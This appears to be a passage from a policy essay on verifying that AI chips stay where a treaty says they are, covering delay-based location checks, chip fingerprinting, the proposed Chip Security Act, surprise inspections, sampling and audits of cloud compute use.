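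Other estimates fall in a similar range. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports compulsory checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects precision only to the level of a country unless a landmark is very close. That is enough to confirm that chips are in H, except near a border. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of the chips.

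A quick reply proves that a chip is near the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply proves very little, because the owner may have delayed it. The method suits a treaty in which A has to show that its declared chips in H are there. It cannot find chips that A never declared, because it works only on chips that reply.

A might also cheat by moving its chips home from H and leaving a single machine behind to reply for them. To prevent this, each chip signs its replies with a secret key, but Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They tried identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, their program identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run and every time when it could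 use the better of two runs. Alpay and Alpay also use such a fingerprint to tie a reply to a particular chip.

Tee and Happel tested few chips and do not yet know whether the fingerprints survive transport, heat or years of use. Small variations in run time could also hide a move. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of just 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, could be enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres.

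Rivals would also have to agree on who runs the landmarks, since whoever controls them can falsify the result. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party operate them for American export controls. It presents delay checks backed by physical inspections as the most workable approach, but warns that the checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. A treaty would need an operator that both Washington and Beijing trusted, or two separate networks.

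American law may soon require part of this equipment. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip advanced chips with a way to check their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Congressman Bill Foster the company could do this. Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Senators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of stricter chip measures in that act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

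The act would cover exported American chips, so a treaty would need an equivalent for Chinese ones. Foreign buyers may also object to the act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location checks would give attackers a way into systems in allied countries as well as American ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a partial answer to the privacy side of this concern, which is for the chip to prove that it is in a permitted area without revealing where.

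### Inspections

A determined owner can deceive inspectors who visit a site and compare serial numbers with the register. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors alleged that the men had illegally sent servers to China and replaced them with dummy machines carrying genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. One of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch the machines on and check that they work.

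Inspections also need an element of surprise, because owners who know the date can move equipment beforehand. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, and only as one of several options. *An International Agreement* would give inspectors access within 24 hours of the council's decision and let officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

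Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1 per cent of H's 3 million registered chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheap way to take such a sample, in which the authorities name particular chips and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby embassy. Data centres already replace faulty chips, and at the 0.45 per cent a year that one study found, H would replace about 13,500 anyway, so 300 more would add little. An owner could try to send a replica, so the embassy would need staff who could recognise one.

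### Who uses the chips

Inspectors would find it much harder to learn who uses a chip than where it is. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks for export controls. Three of their six location checks, including on-site inspection and measuring signal delay, get a "high" rating for effectiveness, while no check on buyers or uses gets more than "medium". These ratings are judgements rather than test results, but the pattern is plausible because a chip has a physical position, while its user may be only a name on a contract.

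The most direct check would be an audit of the cloud operator. Auditors would use the operator's logs and bills to calculate the computing power supplied to each customer, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time in use and the share of that speed the customer used. An operator that reported half the true share would halve the customer's total. A customer could also spread its work over several operators, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that operators share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

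*Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* proposes a check that relies less on the operator's honesty. Separate devices, secured by the inspectors, would test samples of the declared work and compare the total with the data centre's power use. If the declared customers accounted for only half of the electricity, someone else would be using the rest, which might expose a hidden lease-back. Inspectors could attach these devices to existing chips. A meter on the chip itself would be more direct, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls counting operations inside the chip the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal.

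These audits would show which customer had paid, but A might rent through a company in H that looked local. Checks on ownership and line of business would help catch careless evaders but not a front company with a credible story. A finished model is even harder to trace, since H can send the file over an encrypted connection or on a storage drive. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the training itself, which occupies many chips for weeks, and staff might tell them who had ordered it. The whistleblower protections in *An International Agreement*, which include asylum for whistleblowers and their families, may therefore do more to enforce a chip clause than another sensor would.
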